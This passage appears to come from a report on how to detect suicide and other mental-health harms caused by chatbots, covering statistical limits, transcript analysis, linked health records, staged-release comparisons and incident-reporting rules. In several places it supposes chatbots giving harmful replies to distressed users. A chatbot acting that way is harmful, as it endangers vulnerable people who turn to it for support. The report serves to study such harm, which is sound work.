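Even perfect reporting would not show which deaths a chatbot had caused. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has a million users and that 150 of them would die by suicide in a year if the chatbot didn't exist. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, or about 12, so any total within two standard deviations, from about 126 to 174, would be unremarkable. If the chatbot caused ten more deaths, the total would rise to about 160, which is still within that range.

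Waiting for more data wouldn't help much. Detecting ten extra deaths a year at the usual threshold of two standard deviations would take about six years, and the maker would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

Chance has less effect on the results of a larger service, but the baseline suicide rate among its users is still uncertain. People who seek emotional support from a chatbot probably have a higher suicide risk than the general population, but nobody knows how much higher. The last column of the table shows the error if the estimate of expected deaths is wrong by 10%.

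| Users | Expected deaths | Chance variation | Extra deaths from the chatbot | Error in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 150 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 million | 1,500 | 39 | 100 | 150 |
| 100 million | 15,000 | 122 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

With 100 million users, the thousand extra deaths far exceed chance variation but are still within the possible error in the baseline. Totals also show only the net effect, so a chatbot that caused ten deaths and prevented ten others would leave the total at 150.

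Transcripts could reveal harm that doesn't show up in the total number of deaths. Suppose that in any month 2% of users at similar risk get a harmful reply. About three of the 150 people who would have died anyway would have had such a reply in their last month by coincidence. If the ten extra deaths all followed harmful replies, an investigator who read the last month of all 160 people's chats would find 13 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

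This calculation works only if the 2% rate comes from users who were as distressed as those who died. People closest to suicide tend to talk about it most, which gives the chatbot more opportunities to reply badly. If equally distressed users who survived got harmful replies at a rate of 8%, coincidence would account for all 13 cases. The investigator therefore needs transcripts from these survivors as well as from those who died.

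The investigator also has to know which users died, but the company may see only that an account has become inactive. With users' consent, someone could link accounts to death and hospital records. These records would also show whether a person's illness began before their first conversation with the chatbot. Unlike the Danish search of psychiatric notes, this method would not depend on patients mentioning the chatbot.

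Linked records would also let researchers study outcomes more common than death. At the US ratio of about 46 suicide attempts per death, 150 deaths correspond to 6,900 attempts, with chance variation of about 83. If the chatbot raised attempts in the same proportion as deaths, there would be 460 more, which would be easy to detect if the baseline is correct. However, hospitals would record only some of these attempts.

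A comparison group accounts for the baseline rate of attempts. Companies often release updates in stages, so a maker could randomly choose which million users get an update first and compare them with a million who are still waiting. A difference of 460 attempts would be nearly four times the chance variation. This comparison would measure the effect of the update, not of the chatbot as a whole. It would need ethical review, but a staged release without measurement exposes the same people to the same update, and the company learns less from it.

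A manufacturer does not need this evidence to file an incident report. The MHRA asks only whether someone suspects that the device contributed to the harm, so a lack of proof about what caused a death does not justify failing to report it.

### Substitutes for products outside device law

Public databases are the usual substitute for a regulator's records on ChatGPT and most wellness apps. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incident monitor both draw mainly on news coverage. They are useful for finding hazards, and a therapy chatbot's maker could check them in an afternoon. But news outlets favor deaths and lawsuits, which skews the entries, and the case of the woman in Leeds would be unlikely to appear in either database. Companies also don't have to investigate entries or reply to them.

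Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes one broader duty, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This could cover a death linked to ChatGPT. As under device law, though, reporting depends on the developer finding out about the incident and accepting that its model may be linked to it.

Some people who describe harm from chatbots on forums would never report it to a company or regulator. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. They used language models to assign each post a main theme. One user, who probably never filed a complaint, described depending on a chatbot for about a year, until one of its replies distressed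 them so much that they felt guilty and ashamed.

Only 56 posts, or 4.7%, were mainly about harm to mental health or harmful replies, while 146 were about threats such as AI escaping human control. The percentages imply a total of about 1,185 posts, roughly half the number collected. Posters may be more candid because they are anonymous, but researchers can't check their age, diagnosis or version of events. Researchers also can't use the posts to estimate how common a problem is, because people join a group about chatbot addiction when they already think they have a problem.

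If a therapy chatbot is regulated as a medical device and its maker sees a Reddit post in which a user describes harm, the maker has to consider whether to report it to the MHRA.

Donated transcripts are the best of the three substitutes because they preserve the chatbot's replies in order. Moore and colleagues' study of delusions used such transcripts, but only from people who reported harm. A permanent donation scheme could also recruit ordinary users as a comparison group. Donors would need help removing other people's details, such as those of a spouse mentioned in messages about a divorce.

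Users who have died can't donate their chats, which may be the most informative. Some will have deleted their chats. To collect the rest, a donation scheme would need users to give permission in advance or relatives to get into the accounts.
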